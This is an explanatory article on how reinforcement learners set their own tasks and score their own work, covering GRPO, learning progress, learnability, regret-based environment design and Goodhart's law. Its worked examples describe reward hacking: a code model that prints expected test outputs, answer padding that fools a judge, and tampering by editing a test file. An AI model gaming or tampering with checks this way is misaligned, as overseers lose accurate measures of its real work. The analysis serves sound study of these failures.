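# Self-generated curricula and environment design in reinforcement learning, and whether agents can evaluate their own progress

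## How a learner can set its own tasks and score its own work

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a number that rates the result, and changes so that better-rated behaviour becomes more likely. People usually pick the tasks, build the world in which the program acts and write the rule that produces the number. Since the early 1990s, researchers have also tried having the learner, or a second model trained beside it, choose or invent the practice tasks. In some systems, the learner or second model also decides whether an attempt succeeded. The selection and order of training tasks is called a curriculum. In environment design, the system also generates or alters the world's layout, its rules or the state in which the learner starts.

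The main reason to have a learner set and score its own tasks is scale. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that people cannot keep pace with the amount and difficulty of the experience that models now generate. A machine can produce and mark exercises around the clock, but nothing in such a system guarantees that a high-scoring learner has achieved the result people wanted.

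### From attempt to update

A policy is the rule the learner uses to pick its actions. For a robot, it maps sensor readings to motor commands. For a language model, it is the network that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. An attempt (also called a "rollout" or "episode") is one run of the policy at one task. The reward is the attempt's score, often 1 for success and 0 for failure. The update is the change to the policy's parameters after a batch of attempts.

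In most updates, the training program subtracts a baseline, roughly the reward expected on the task, from the reward the attempt earned. The difference is called the attempt's advantage. The update makes the actions in that attempt more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The larger the advantage in either direction, the larger the change.

Where the baseline comes from is a practical matter with large costs. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method, trains a second network to predict it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, pointed out that this second network is typically about as large as the policy and so adds a heavy load of memory and computation. Its alternative, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), needs no such network. The policy answers the same question several times, and the average reward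 of the group serves as the baseline. For attempt i with reward r_i, the advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose a model answers a problem eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. GRPO also limits how far each update can move the policy and penalises drift from a reference copy of the model.

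*DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 answers per question. GRPO often uses so many because an answer's advantage depends only on how it compares with the others in its group, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, explains. In *DeepSeekMath*, training on about 144,000 questions raised the scores of a model with 7 billion parameters from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of harder competition problems.

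Under this formula, if all eight answers are right, or all eight wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the task. The choice of task therefore determines whether there is any training signal. The formula also takes the rewards as given. As Yang and colleagues note, the optimiser does not require an external check behind them, so a wrong answer with a reward of 1 is reinforced as much as a right one.

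GRPO gives every word and action in an attempt the same advantage, so a good move in a failed attempt counts as bad. Beechey, Yuen and colleagues (2026), who train agents to operate mobile phones in *Darwin Mobile Agent*, argue that this must do harm when tasks take many steps, and they use PPO instead.

### Why the order of tasks matters

Imagine a task made of 20 choices, each between two options, with a reward only if all 20 are right. A learner that chooses at random succeeds once in 2^20 attempts, or about once in a million. Until that happens every attempt earns zero and the update has nothing to work with. Now let the learner start with 15 of the choices already made correctly, five steps from the goal. It succeeds once in 2^5 = 32 attempts. Once it has mastered those five, it can start ten steps away; only five choices are new, so the odds are again one in 32. Four such stages cover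 the whole task. On average they take 128 attempts to produce a first success at each stage, instead of a million to produce one. (Real learners need more than one success per stage, but the ratio hardly suffers.)

*DISCOVER* (2025) describes how traditional methods depend on finding a reward by chance, which becomes very unlikely when a task is long. *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) started training next to the goal and worked backward in robot manipulation tasks, such as sliding a ring to the bottom of a peg. The program took short random walks from start states that had yielded some reward but still needed practice, and used the places it reached as new starts. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020), a survey, gives the selection rule, which is to keep the start states whose expected reward lies between a minimum and a maximum that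 the experimenter sets by hand, so that progress is possible but not too easy.

This works only if the goal is known and the learner can be placed near it, which is possible in a simulator but not in much real work. One could instead reward the learner for partial success, such as each correct choice out of the 20. *Reverse Curriculum Generation* warns that such denser rewards may lead to undesired behaviour.

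### Proposer, solver and judge

Most systems that set their own tasks follow the same loop. A proposer sets a task. A solver, the model in training, attempts it, usually several times. A judge decides whether each attempt succeeded. The verdicts become rewards that update the solver and, in many systems, the proposer too. The proposer then sets the next task. Some papers call the proposer a teacher, challenger or conjecturer, and the solver a student, executor or prover.

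Each part can be anything from a fixed human product to a trained model. The proposer may be a list of exercises that people wrote, a program that varies them, a separate network, or the solver's own network under a different instruction. The judge may be a person, an answer key, a program that runs the solver's code, a model trained on human preferences, or again the solver itself. A judge whose verdict does not depend on the solver's opinion, such as a proof checker, is a verifier, and a reward computed from its result or from a known correct answer is a grounded reward. A self-assigned reward comes from the model's own outputs, for example from its confidence or from the agreement among its answers. ("Judge" has a second use in the literature. The 2020 survey describes a system whose "judge" predicted the reward that the solver would get on a proposed goal. That is a forecast of difficulty,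 made before any attempt.)

Yang and colleagues divide the possibilities into five levels. At the first, people supply an answer or a verdict for each training example. At the second, a reusable evaluator applies human criteria to many examples. At the third, the reward comes from other evidence, such as the model's own confidence or observable events in an environment. At the fourth, the tasks and environments also arise during training. At the fifth, the rewards, tasks and policy all adapt to one another, while people set only the broad aims and safety limits and provide independent oversight. The levels classify systems by who does the work, not by their ability or reliability, and the survey links each step up to a new source of error.

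How much can go wrong also depends on what the proposer controls. If it only chooses among given tasks, each task is as sound as its human author made it, and the worst outcome is poor practice. If it generates tasks, it can produce a question with no answer, or one whose supposed answer is false. If it generates whole environments, the environment itself can also be faulty, so that a plan that succeeds there would fail anywhere else. But a proposer that generates tasks or environments can keep supplying useful exercises after the solver has mastered everything on a fixed list. Researchers use the term "open-ended learning" for training that is meant to keep producing new, learnable tasks with no fixed final task.

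### Three meanings of evaluating one's own progress

People who ask whether a learner can evaluate its own progress may mean any of three judgements, which inform different training decisions.

Scoring a single attempt means deciding whether an answer or program is correct. The policy update uses this score directly, so marking a wrong attempt as correct makes the learner more likely to repeat the mistake.

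Learning progress is the change in a learner's competence on a kind of task over recent training, and a proposer can use it to decide what to set next and what to drop. (The section "Theory: which task should come next" gives the formulas.) An error in estimating this progress wastes practice but does not in itself reward a wrong answer. Estimating progress and judging individual attempts can also fail independently. A learner that solves three problems out of ten, and later five out of ten, may have improved or may have been lucky, because a difference of that size is within one standard error even if all twenty verdicts were correct. Now suppose a judge passes every correct attempt and one failure in five. If the true success rate is p, the measured rate is 0.2 + 0.8p, which rises and falls with p. As long as the judge's error rate stays constant, the estimate of improvement points in the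 right direction, but the update still rewards the failures that the judge passes.

An agent may spend hours on a research project, or dozens of steps in a phone application, and then report that the job is done. That report can determine when the agent stops and whether anyone checks its work. In the system of Beechey and colleagues, a new task begins when the agent signals completion or runs out of steps. ZeroGUI, a system described by Yang and colleagues for training agents on graphical interfaces, keeps the agent's claim of success separate from its reward. A model that reads both images and text judges the task from screenshots without seeing that claim, and an attempt counts as a success only if repeated judgements are unanimous. Beechey and colleagues, by contrast, eventually want to move both the curriculum and the verification from the environment into the agent, but their experiments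 test only the first stage of that plan, which is training the policy.

### Origins

The idea of rewarding a machine for its own learning predates language models. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, set out to fix his earlier scheme, which rewarded a controller for encountering events its predictive model had failed to predict. Surprise is a sensible guide as long as the surprising events can be learned. Where the world is partly random, though, the predictions never improve, and the controller keeps earning reward for watching noise.

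Schmidhuber's remedy was to reward expected improvement instead of error. A "confidence module" learned to estimate how reliable the predictive model was in each situation, and the controller's reward was the change in that estimate. The reward therefore depended on the learner's estimate of its own reliability, but the module learned to make that estimate from the model's actual prediction errors in the environment. In an artificial world of 100 states, with partly random reactions, the error on the predictable part fell up to ten times faster than under random exploration. The test was small, and random exploration is a weak baseline. Bonuses for novelty, surprise or learning are now called curiosity rewards.

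Robotics researchers came to the same idea from child development. In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) argued that handmade curricula would not be enough for a robot with thousands of skills to learn. Someone would have to write graded versions and a reward for every skill, and people often misjudge what a robot will find easy. They also warned that a robot that seeks surprise might keep running into a wall because it cannot predict the bounce.

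A robot can also exploit a reward for progress, as *The Playground Experiment* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues, 2004) illustrates with a television showing only static. If the robot compares its present error with its error a moment ago, it can look at the static, close its eyes and register a large improvement, over and over. To prevent this, the program divided the robot's experience into regions of similar situations and computed learning progress within each one, as the average error some time ago minus the average error now. Errors with closed eyes are then compared only with earlier errors with closed eyes, so closing the eyes shows no progress.

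They tried this with a Sony AIBO robot dog on a baby's play mat, with one toy to bite and one to bash. In a typical run, the robot first moved at random, then mostly looked around, then bit and bashed without aim, then turned towards the toys, and finally bit the first toy and bashed the second. At times in the last phase, it matched the action to the toy 30 times as often as it would have by choosing at random. Nobody had programmed this sequence. The five phases are the researchers' interpretation, and their order varied somewhat between runs.

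In *POWERPLAY*, Schmidhuber (2011) moved from curiosity to explicit tasks that the system sets for itself. PowerPlay searches for a new task together with a modification of the solver. It accepts the two only after showing that the old solver cannot do the task and that the modified solver can, while still solving every earlier task. Each task includes a fixed procedure for checking a solution. In a forerunner from 1997 to 2002, two modules bet against each other on the outcome of experiments, and running the experiment settled the bet. Both designs let the system choose what to try but prevent it from changing how the outcome is judged.

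Strict checking can ensure that a learner has really gained each skill on its growing list, but not that the skills are useful. Schmidhuber acknowledged that self-set tasks would not help with some externally set ones and might even slow the search for a solution. He also advised against letting a general version of the system run freely on the internet, since its curiosity "may conflict with human intentions on occasion".

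### When the score stands in for the goal

PowerPlay assumes tasks that come with an exact test of success. Much of what people want from a machine has no such test, so the reward is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the real aim. Yang and colleagues use "proxy" for the scores of trained reward models and of language models that act as judges. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without achieving what it was meant to measure. Programs that score work by running tests have the same problem if the tests are incomplete. The general warning is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

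Suppose a model learns to write programs that sort lists, and the judge runs each program on the same three lists. In 99 of 100 attempts the model tries to write a real sorting program, and half of these work. In the remaining attempt it writes a program that only prints the three expected results. At this point the pass rate is an accurate measure of sorting ability, since about 50.5% of attempts pass and 49.5% really sort. But the printing program always passes, so its advantage under GRPO is never negative, while real sorting attempts fail about as often as they pass. Unless those attempts improve quickly, repeated updates shift the model towards printing. Eventually the pass rate roughly doubles to 100%, but none of the programs sort. Testing them on a fourth list would have revealed the problem at any time.

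## Theory: which task should come next

Even with a perfect judge, a proposer has to choose among many possible tasks. The best task is the one that will improve the learner most, but nobody can measure that improvement before the learner practices. Researchers therefore score tasks by something they can estimate beforehand: how fast the learner has been improving, how often it succeeds, or how far it falls short of the best possible result. They can estimate the success rate from recent attempts alone, and the rate of improvement by comparing those with older attempts. Calculating the shortfall requires knowing the best possible result, which the learner usually does not know.

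### Learning progress

Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues (2017), in *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning*, define progress on task i as the change in the learner's score since it last trained on that task:

r_t = x_i(t) − x_i(t′),

where t′ is the time of that earlier training. If the proposer adds up these changes over a whole run, the intermediate scores cancel and only the final score on each task remains (assuming that every score starts at zero). Maximising total progress therefore means maximising the sum of the final scores. A proposer cannot plan the whole run in advance, though, so it favours the task on which the learner is improving fastest now. That is a rule of thumb, and the cancellation does not prove it right.

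A single change in score is mostly noise. If the proposer measures a success rate p twice, from n attempts each time, the difference has a standard error of √(2p(1−p)/n). Near p = 0.5, reducing that error to five percentage points takes 200 attempts per measurement. Matiisen and colleagues smooth the changes with a moving average, Q ← αr + (1−α)Q, where r is the newest change and α is its weight. In another version, they fit a line through the last several scores and use its slope.

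They then take the absolute value, because a falling score means that the learner is forgetting a skill and should practise it again. Averaging first makes chance gains and losses mostly cancel. On a task where the true success rate stays at 0.5, two measurements of ten attempts each differ by about 0.18 on average by chance, so a proposer that took the absolute value of every change before averaging would record steady progress where there is none.

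*Mastering Rate based Curriculum Learning* (2020) describes two situations in which even a perfect estimate of progress leads to bad choices. Suppose task A is slow to learn, task B is even slower, and skill at A makes B easier. At the start, the learner fails at both tasks and makes no progress on either, so the proposer spends half the training on B, which the learner cannot yet begin to learn. The waste grows with more tasks. Later, when the learner has almost mastered A, it still makes a little progress on A and none on B, so the proposer keeps choosing A, although practice on B would probably improve both.

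The criterion remains in use despite these faults. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) uses absolute learning progress to represent conventional curricula. Its adaptive methods choose tasks uniformly for the first 16 rounds, and the formula that turns scores into probabilities returns to a uniform choice whenever every score is zero. These uniform choices keep the proposer from getting stuck at the start but don't identify which tasks it should try first.

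### The noisy TV

Researchers now use the name "noisy-TV problem" for the trap that Schmidhuber found in rewards for surprise. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the standard example, in which an agent that earns a bonus for new experiences walks through a maze, comes to a television showing random pictures and stays there. In a variant, the agent holds the remote control and can produce the noise itself.

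Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, treat the next observation as a predictable part g plus noise. If the learner predicts f, and the noise has variance σ², the average squared error is

(g − f)² + σ².

Experience can close the gap between g and f (epistemic uncertainty) but cannot reduce σ² (aleatoric uncertainty). Suppose a learner can visit a noiseless corridor, where its squared error falls from 1 to 0 as it learns, or a screen of random pictures with σ² = 25. If the reward is the error, it soon drops to zero in the corridor but continues to average 25 at the screen. If the reward is the fall in error, it totals 1 in the corridor and averages zero at the screen. A plain novelty bonus has the same flaw as the reward for error, because random pictures are always new.

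To compute such a reward, the learner needs a record of how wrong it used to be. Hou and colleagues' program has a dynamics network, which predicts the next observation, and an error network, which predicts how large the dynamics network's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is the predicted old error minus the actual new error, both on a logarithmic scale. The error network's role is similar to that of Schmidhuber's confidence module.

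Hou and colleagues relate the reward to information gain, the amount by which new data change the model's beliefs about its own parameters. Under a technical condition, the reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero, and otherwise it is at least the information gain divided by a positive constant. They conclude that a larger reward indicates more learning. The inequality only partly supports this, because it rules out a large information gain when the reward is small but allows a small one when the reward is large. The proof also assumes independent Gaussian noise, and they concede that the result is hard to analyse without it.

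### Learnability

A simpler criterion ignores the past and looks only at how often the learner succeeds now. On a pass-or-fail task, the reward r is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its mean is p. Since 1² = 1 and 0² = 0, the mean of r² is also p. The variance of the reward is therefore

mean of r² − (mean of r)² = p − p² = p(1 − p).

This is the task's learnability. It is zero when the learner always fails or always succeeds, and it peaks at 0.25 when the learner succeeds half the time.

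Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) offer a second interpretation of p(1 − p) in *No Regrets*. They treat p as the chance that an attempt yields a success to learn from and 1 − p as the room left for improvement, so the product roughly estimates the expected improvement. They also cite a proof by Tzannetos and colleagues that, in two simple learning settings, training on the task with the highest p(1 − p) most improves the training objective at the next step, though the formula is only a heuristic outside those settings.

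The variance matters directly for group-based methods such as GRPO, which get no training signal from a group whose attempts all fail or all succeed. With 16 independent attempts, all fail with probability (1 − p)^16 and all succeed with probability p^16.

| Success rate p | Learnability p(1 − p) | Groups of 16 with no training signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 85.1% |
| 0.05 | 0.0475 | 44.0% |
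| 0.10 | 0.0900 | 18.5% |
| 0.25 | 0.1875 | 1.0% |
| 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 85.1% |

The wasted groups consist entirely of failures at p = 0.01 and of successes at p = 0.99. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies rare outcomes. A single success among 16 attempts, for example, gets an advantage of about +3.87. For GRPO, avoiding extreme success rates therefore matters more than hitting one half exactly. A task that the learner solves a quarter of the time gives a usable group in 99 cases out of 100. Designers of proposers for language models have built rewards on the same idea (see "Experiments in which a language model sets problems and a program checks the answers").

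Measuring learnability requires little self-knowledge from the learner, but estimating even a success rate takes repeated attempts. A learner with a success rate of p = 0.05 on a task has a 44% chance of failing 16 attempts in a row, and a proposer that sees only those failures will score the task as impossible.

Learnability also has a noisy-TV problem. In a game of guessing fair coin tosses, every learner succeeds half the time forever, so learnability stays at its maximum although there is nothing to learn. Properly averaged learning progress would be near zero. The learnability formula measures inconsistency, which signals room for improvement only if skill could remove it. This is one reason why *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) extends learnability only to deterministic environments, where the same actions always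 have the same result.

### Choosing worlds: a game between teacher and student

A proposer that builds whole worlds may build some that nobody can solve. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) describes a setup in which developers supply an environment with some settings left open, such as the positions of walls in a maze. Each choice of settings gives a particular world, or level. A teacher (the proposer) picks levels, and a student (the solver) trains in them to maximise its return, the total reward for an attempt, usually with later rewards counted a little less. The student's aim is fixed, but the designer must choose what the teacher should maximise.

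An invented example with three levels shows how much that decision matters. Regret is the best achievable return on a level minus the student's return.

| Level | Student's return | Best achievable return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Winding maze | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Goal sealed behind walls | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A worst-case teacher picks the level with the lowest return, which is the one with the sealed goal. Every attempt there earns zero, so the student learns nothing and the teacher keeps picking the same level. A regret-maximising teacher picks the maze instead, because the level with the sealed goal has zero regret, since even a perfect student would score zero on it. As the student improves in the maze, the regret falls and the teacher has to find another weakness. Domain randomisation, the simplest alternative, draws levels at random. It doesn't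 get stuck on the sealed goal, but randomly scattered walls rarely form a maze.

The student that does best against a regret-maximising teacher follows a minimax-regret policy, meaning one whose largest regret on any level is as small as possible. Dennis and colleagues prove that every such policy succeeds on all levels where success is possible, given two conditions. At least one policy must succeed on all those levels, and the gap between the worst success and the best failure must be wider than the spread of returns within either class. A policy that succeeds on all solvable levels then has a regret smaller than the gap on every level, while a policy that fails a solvable level has a regret at least as large as the gap there, so the failing policy cannot be minimax-regret.

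Payoff tables show how rules other than minimax regret can select the wrong policy. In one example, the first policy earns 0 on both of two levels, and the second earns 100 on one and −1 on the other. A worst-case rule selects the first policy because 0 is better than −1. Minimax regret selects the second because its largest regret is 1, compared with 100 for the first. Averaging fails in a different example, where returns of 75 or more count as success. A policy that earns 75 on all five levels has a lower average than policies that earn 100 on four levels and 0 on the fifth, which average 80. Minimax regret selects the steady policy because its largest regret is 25, compared with 100 for each of the others.

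The main theorem is about what happens when teacher and student train against each other. Dennis and colleagues call their method PAIRED, and it adds a second student, the antagonist, whose return serves as the yardstick for the main student, the protagonist. The theorem needs two assumptions: that the protagonist, antagonist and teacher are at a Nash equilibrium, a state in which none of them can gain by changing its behaviour alone, and that the antagonist and teacher, acting together, have found the best possible reply to the protagonist. In that case the protagonist's policy satisfies

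π ∈ argmin over policies of (max over levels and antagonists of regret),

so it is a minimax-regret policy. The proof treats antagonist and teacher as one player in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, and applies the classical minimax theorem. Without the joint best reply, Dennis and colleagues can show only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level. If the antagonist is weak, that promises very little.

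### What stands in for regret

To compute regret exactly, the teacher would need to know the best achievable return on every level. In a small maze, a program can calculate this by finding the shortest path. In most environments, it would require already having an optimal policy for each level, which would leave little reason to train. Practical systems therefore use substitutes for the best return, and each substitute introduces its own errors.

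PAIRED uses the antagonist. Both students make several attempts at the level, and the estimate is

(antagonist's highest return) − (protagonist's average return).

If the best possible return is 1.0, the antagonist reaches 0.6 and the protagonist averages 0.4, the estimated regret is 0.2 while the true regret is 0.6. If both students fail a solvable level, the estimate is zero. Because the estimate compares a maximum with an average, it can also equal the learnability instead of the true regret. If both students have the same success rate p on a pass-or-fail level and the antagonist gets two attempts, it succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)². The expected estimate is then 1 − (1 − p)² − p, which simplifies to p(1 − p), the learnability. The true regret on a solvable level is 1 − p, which is highest when neither student ever solves it.

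The antagonist does help keep levels within reach. When the reward includes a bonus for speed, the antagonist scores higher on easy levels, so the teacher gains most from the easiest level that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot. But the teacher must first find a solvable level by chance. Dennis and colleagues suspect that one way of letting the teacher place walls worked so badly because its random early designs were more often impossible, so every student scored zero and the teacher had no regret to learn from.

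Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, do without a second student. They use the value network that many learners already train, whose output V(s) forecasts the return still to come from state s. At each step t, the surprise is

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t),

the reward just received plus the discounted new forecast, minus the old forecast. Positive value loss sums the discounted surprises from each step onward, replaces negative sums with zero, and averages over the T steps of the attempt:

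(1/T) Σ_t max( Σ_{k≥t} (γλ)^{k−t} δ_k , 0 ).

Here γ is the discount for later rewards and λ sets how quickly the weight of later surprises fades. The score is high when things went better than the learner expected. Maximum Monte Carlo compares the forecast with the highest return R_max that the learner has ever achieved on the level:

(1/T) Σ_t ( R_max − V(s_t) ).

Jiang and colleagues point out that positive value loss is heavily biased, because its targets depend on the student's current policy, which may be poor. Using the highest past return instead removes some of that bias, because it does not change when the policy gets worse. But if the student has never solved a level, it has no high return recorded for that level.

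Positive value loss and maximum Monte Carlo both depend on how well the student forecasts its own success. On a one-step, pass-or-fail level that the student has solved at least once, an accurate forecast is V = p, where p is the student's success rate. A success then exceeds the forecast by 1 − p and happens with probability p, so positive value loss averages p(1 − p). Maximum Monte Carlo averages 1 − p, the true regret. If the value network instead forecasts the same v for every level, positive value loss averages p(1 − v), which rises with the success rate, and maximum Monte Carlo is 1 − v on every level the student has ever solved, including those it has mastered. A teacher using either score would then keep sending the student back to levels it can already do. Rutherford and colleagues observed something close to this in a simulated robot-navigation task, where the scores had little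 relation to learnability and mastered levels took up much of the training. They suspect that the value forecasts caused this.

### Regret that training cannot remove

Even exact regret can mislead a teacher. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) describes two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the student but have the goal on opposite sides. Reaching the goal earns 1 and going the wrong way earns −1. The student can do no better than choose at random, for an average return of 0. But regret is measured against a policy made for that maze, which would earn 1, so the regret is 1 in both mazes and practice cannot reduce it.

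If we add ordinary mazes, which give a reward of 0.9 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise, the regret in them can never exceed 0.9. A teacher with exact regret therefore sends the student to the two T-mazes forever, even if the student cannot yet solve a single ordinary maze. Training stalls, although all the conditions of minimax regret hold. The worst-case regret is 1, and nothing the student might learn in the ordinary mazes would lower it, so the theorem holds whether or not the student can solve them.

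Their refinement, Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret, plays the usual game to equilibrium and then adds further rounds. Before each new round, it freezes the student's behaviour in every situation that can arise on the levels the teacher chose, and removes those levels from the game. In the example, the student keeps its random choice in the T-mazes and then trains in the ordinary mazes. The rounds continue until the teacher has used every level. Beukman and colleagues prove that the student keeps its original worst-case guarantee throughout, that its regret on the removed levels does not change, and that its worst regret on the remaining levels never increases from one round to the next. The regret on the remaining levels may still not be as low as possible, because the frozen behaviour limits what the student can do in situations that old and new levels share.

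In the worst case, the procedure needs as many games as there are levels, and it has to know which situations can arise on which levels. Beukman and colleagues also acknowledge that they built their test worlds to contain irreducible regret. Irreducible regret has caused little trouble on many earlier benchmarks, partly because one policy can do well on all the levels and partly because teachers use crude estimates instead of exact regret. The researchers expect the problem to grow as worlds become more complex and regret estimates improve.

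Switching to learnability would not help the student in the T-mazes. The student succeeds half the time by choosing at random, so both mazes have the maximum learnability of 0.25.

Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, object more broadly that regret measures how much a student could gain on a level, when what counts is how much it does gain. They make a trial update on each level and score the level by how far the student's parameters w move:

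S = ‖w_new − w_old‖² / η,

where η is the step size. The reasoning is that, for a small step, the gain in return is about the slope of the return multiplied by the change in the parameters. If the change is exactly η times the slope, the gain equals the score. This asks almost nothing of the learner beyond its own update. Yuan and colleagues describe the assumptions as idealised, and two of them matter here. An update based on a few attempts contains chance variation as well as the true slope, and squaring it adds the variation to the score, so a level with random rewards can look productive. The score also counts gains on the level itself and ignores losses elsewhere. In the T-mazes, a step towards turning left is a real gain in one maze and an equal loss in the other.

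### Whether training reaches the equilibrium

The guarantees for minimax regret describe an equilibrium and do not show that training gets there. Jiang and colleagues worked out how far the guarantee weakens when a regret-maximising teacher supplies only a fraction q of the levels and a random generator supplies the rest. At equilibrium, the student's worst-case regret is then within

2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − q)

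of the best possible, where B⁺ and B⁻ are the highest and lowest possible returns. With returns between 0 and 1 and q = 0.5, the allowance is 1, the largest regret there can be, so the bound promises nothing. At q = 0.95 it is 0.1. Jiang and colleagues concluded that a student should not update on random levels at all and should use them only to find candidates for replay. Yet Monette and colleagues report that such methods tend to work best in practice when the student also trains on some unfiltered levels.

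Monette and colleagues also argue that PAIRED is unlikely to reach the equilibrium in its theorem. The proof assumes a finite list of fixed policies. Actual students and teachers are neural networks, for which the minimax theorem does not hold and joint training is often unstable. They replace the teacher network with a list of probabilities y, one for each level in a fixed, finite set. The student minimises and the teacher maximises

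Σ_i y_i s_i + βH(y),

where s_i is the score of level i, such as its regret, and H(y) is the entropy, which is larger when the probabilities are more even. The entropy term stops the teacher from putting everything on one level. In the three-level example above, with β = 0.2, the teacher's best reply is to pick the maze 90% of the time, the open room 6% and the sealed goal 4%. More importantly, it gives the teacher a single best reply to any student. With the teacher learning much faster than the student, Monette and colleagues can then prove that training converges.

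At some point in training, the student reaches parameters at which small changes would barely improve its result against the teacher's best reply. Those parameters may be only a local optimum, and the final student may be worse than an earlier one. The leading term of the upper bound on the number of updates is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the tolerance, so halving the tolerance multiplies that term by 16. With the other constants fixed, doubling the length of long episodes can multiply the bound by up to 64.

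The proof requires bounded episodes and rewards, a smooth student policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, and a teacher that gives every level a nonzero probability. It covers any score for which the student's gain is the teacher's loss, including plain negative return. The worst-case teacher, which favours levels with sealed goals, therefore gets the same guarantee as the regret-maximising one. The proof does not cover learnability, because a student that improves from p = 0.1 to p = 0.5 raises the teacher's score as well as its own. Monette and colleagues still got their best results with learnability or a generalised form of it in two of their three test environments. Their working version also uses PPO and swaps new levels into the set during training, and the proof does not allow either.

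### What the theorems take for granted

All these results hold only for the levels that the developers made possible. If the open settings don't include slippery floors, a policy with the lowest possible worst-case regret may still fall on a wet floor. The theorems also don't account for how often a level will occur in use. Minimax regret gives a one-in-a-million level the same weight as an everyday one, so the student may give up a good deal of ordinary performance to protect against the rare case.

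They also assume that the score is right. Return, success rate and regret are all calculated from the judge's verdicts, so a false verdict affects both which tasks the proposer selects and what the learner is rewarded for. If a judge passes one failure in five, an impossible task has a measured success rate of 0.2 and a learnability of 0.16, higher than the true learnability of 0.09 for a task the learner solves one time in ten. A regret-maximising teacher has the same problem. If the antagonist finds a level where it can collect the reward without doing the task, and the protagonist doesn't, the difference counts as regret and the teacher will choose that level again.

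## Theory: what happens when a learner rewards itself

The theorems about curricula assume that the judge's verdicts are correct. Training often still helps at first when the verdicts are wrong, and it can help even when the score comes from the learner's own guesses. A theory of self-reward must explain both why the learner improves and why the improvement may not last.

### Why a flawed score helps first and hurts later

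Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counted less. This list of frequencies is the occupancy measure, η. If R lists the reward for each action in each situation, the expected return is a weighted sum:

J = η · R.

The frequencies a learner can achieve form a solid with flat sides and sharp corners. Training moves the learner through this solid, roughly in the direction that raises the measured reward fastest.

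Suppose that on each attempt a model may check its calculation and may pad its answer with extra text. It checks with probability x and pads with probability y, so the possible policies form a square. People want checking and dislike padding, so the true return is x − 0.5y. The judge instead gives a reward of x + 0.5y, because it misclassifies padding as thoroughness.

| Stage of training | x (checks) | y (pads) | Measured return | True return |
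|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, choosing at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Checking reaches its limit | 1 | 0.75 | 1.375 | 0.625 |
| End | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

At first, the measured return rises fastest when checking increases twice as quickly as padding, and the checking raises the true return more than the padding lowers it. Once the model always checks, only more padding can raise the measured return, so the true return falls.

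The two rewards in this square point 53 degrees apart. Karwowski and colleagues show that if the angle is below 90 degrees and the learner starts inside the solid, the first stretch of training must raise the true return. When the learner hits a side, it can follow only the part of the measured reward's direction that runs along that side, and this part may point away from the true reward. They also prove that the measured gain per unit of movement shrinks along the path of steepest ascent, and they take this to explain why harm becomes more likely as optimisation continues.

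They then trained policies in small simulated worlds (grids, cliffs, trees and randomly generated environments) and varied how hard they optimised the proxy. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true return rose and then fell. Each proxy blended the true reward with a second reward, both drawn at random, so the figure shows that the effect is common but does not estimate how often a reward written by a person or supplied by a model would fail.

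Their remedy is to stop training when the measured gain per unit of movement drops below

sin(θ) × ‖R₁‖,

where ‖R₁‖ is the length of the measured reward's vector and θ is an upper limit on its angle to the true reward. In the padding example the threshold is 0.8 × 1.118 = 0.894. The first stretch earns 1.118 per unit and padding alone earns 0.5, so the rule stops training exactly at the peak.

The rule prevented every fall in their experiments, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss is so large because the rule guards against a fall in every possible true reward within the angle θ, including many that would have kept rising. In the example, it would stop training at the same point even if people liked padding. The rule also needs a trustworthy value for θ, which can't be determined from the measured reward alone. Karwowski and colleagues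 suggest estimating it from expert judgement or from what is known about how the proxy was learned. If the estimate is too small, the guarantee no longer holds.

### A wrong score and a changed scorer

Reward tampering occurs when the learner's actions change the source of its score. In the padding example, the judge's rule was mistaken but never changed. The sorting model in the first section exploited a weak test by printing the expected results. It would have tampered with the test if it had edited the test file so that every program passed. Preventing this requires removing the model's permission to edit the file, since adding more lists to the test would not stop it.

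Karwowski and colleagues analyze Goodhart's law using a fixed reward for each action in each situation. They mention reward corruption, which Everitt and colleagues studied in 2017, as a related problem.

Self-assigned rewards don't fit neatly into either category. The learner doesn't attack the scorer, but every ordinary update changes its answers, and those answers determine the next scores.

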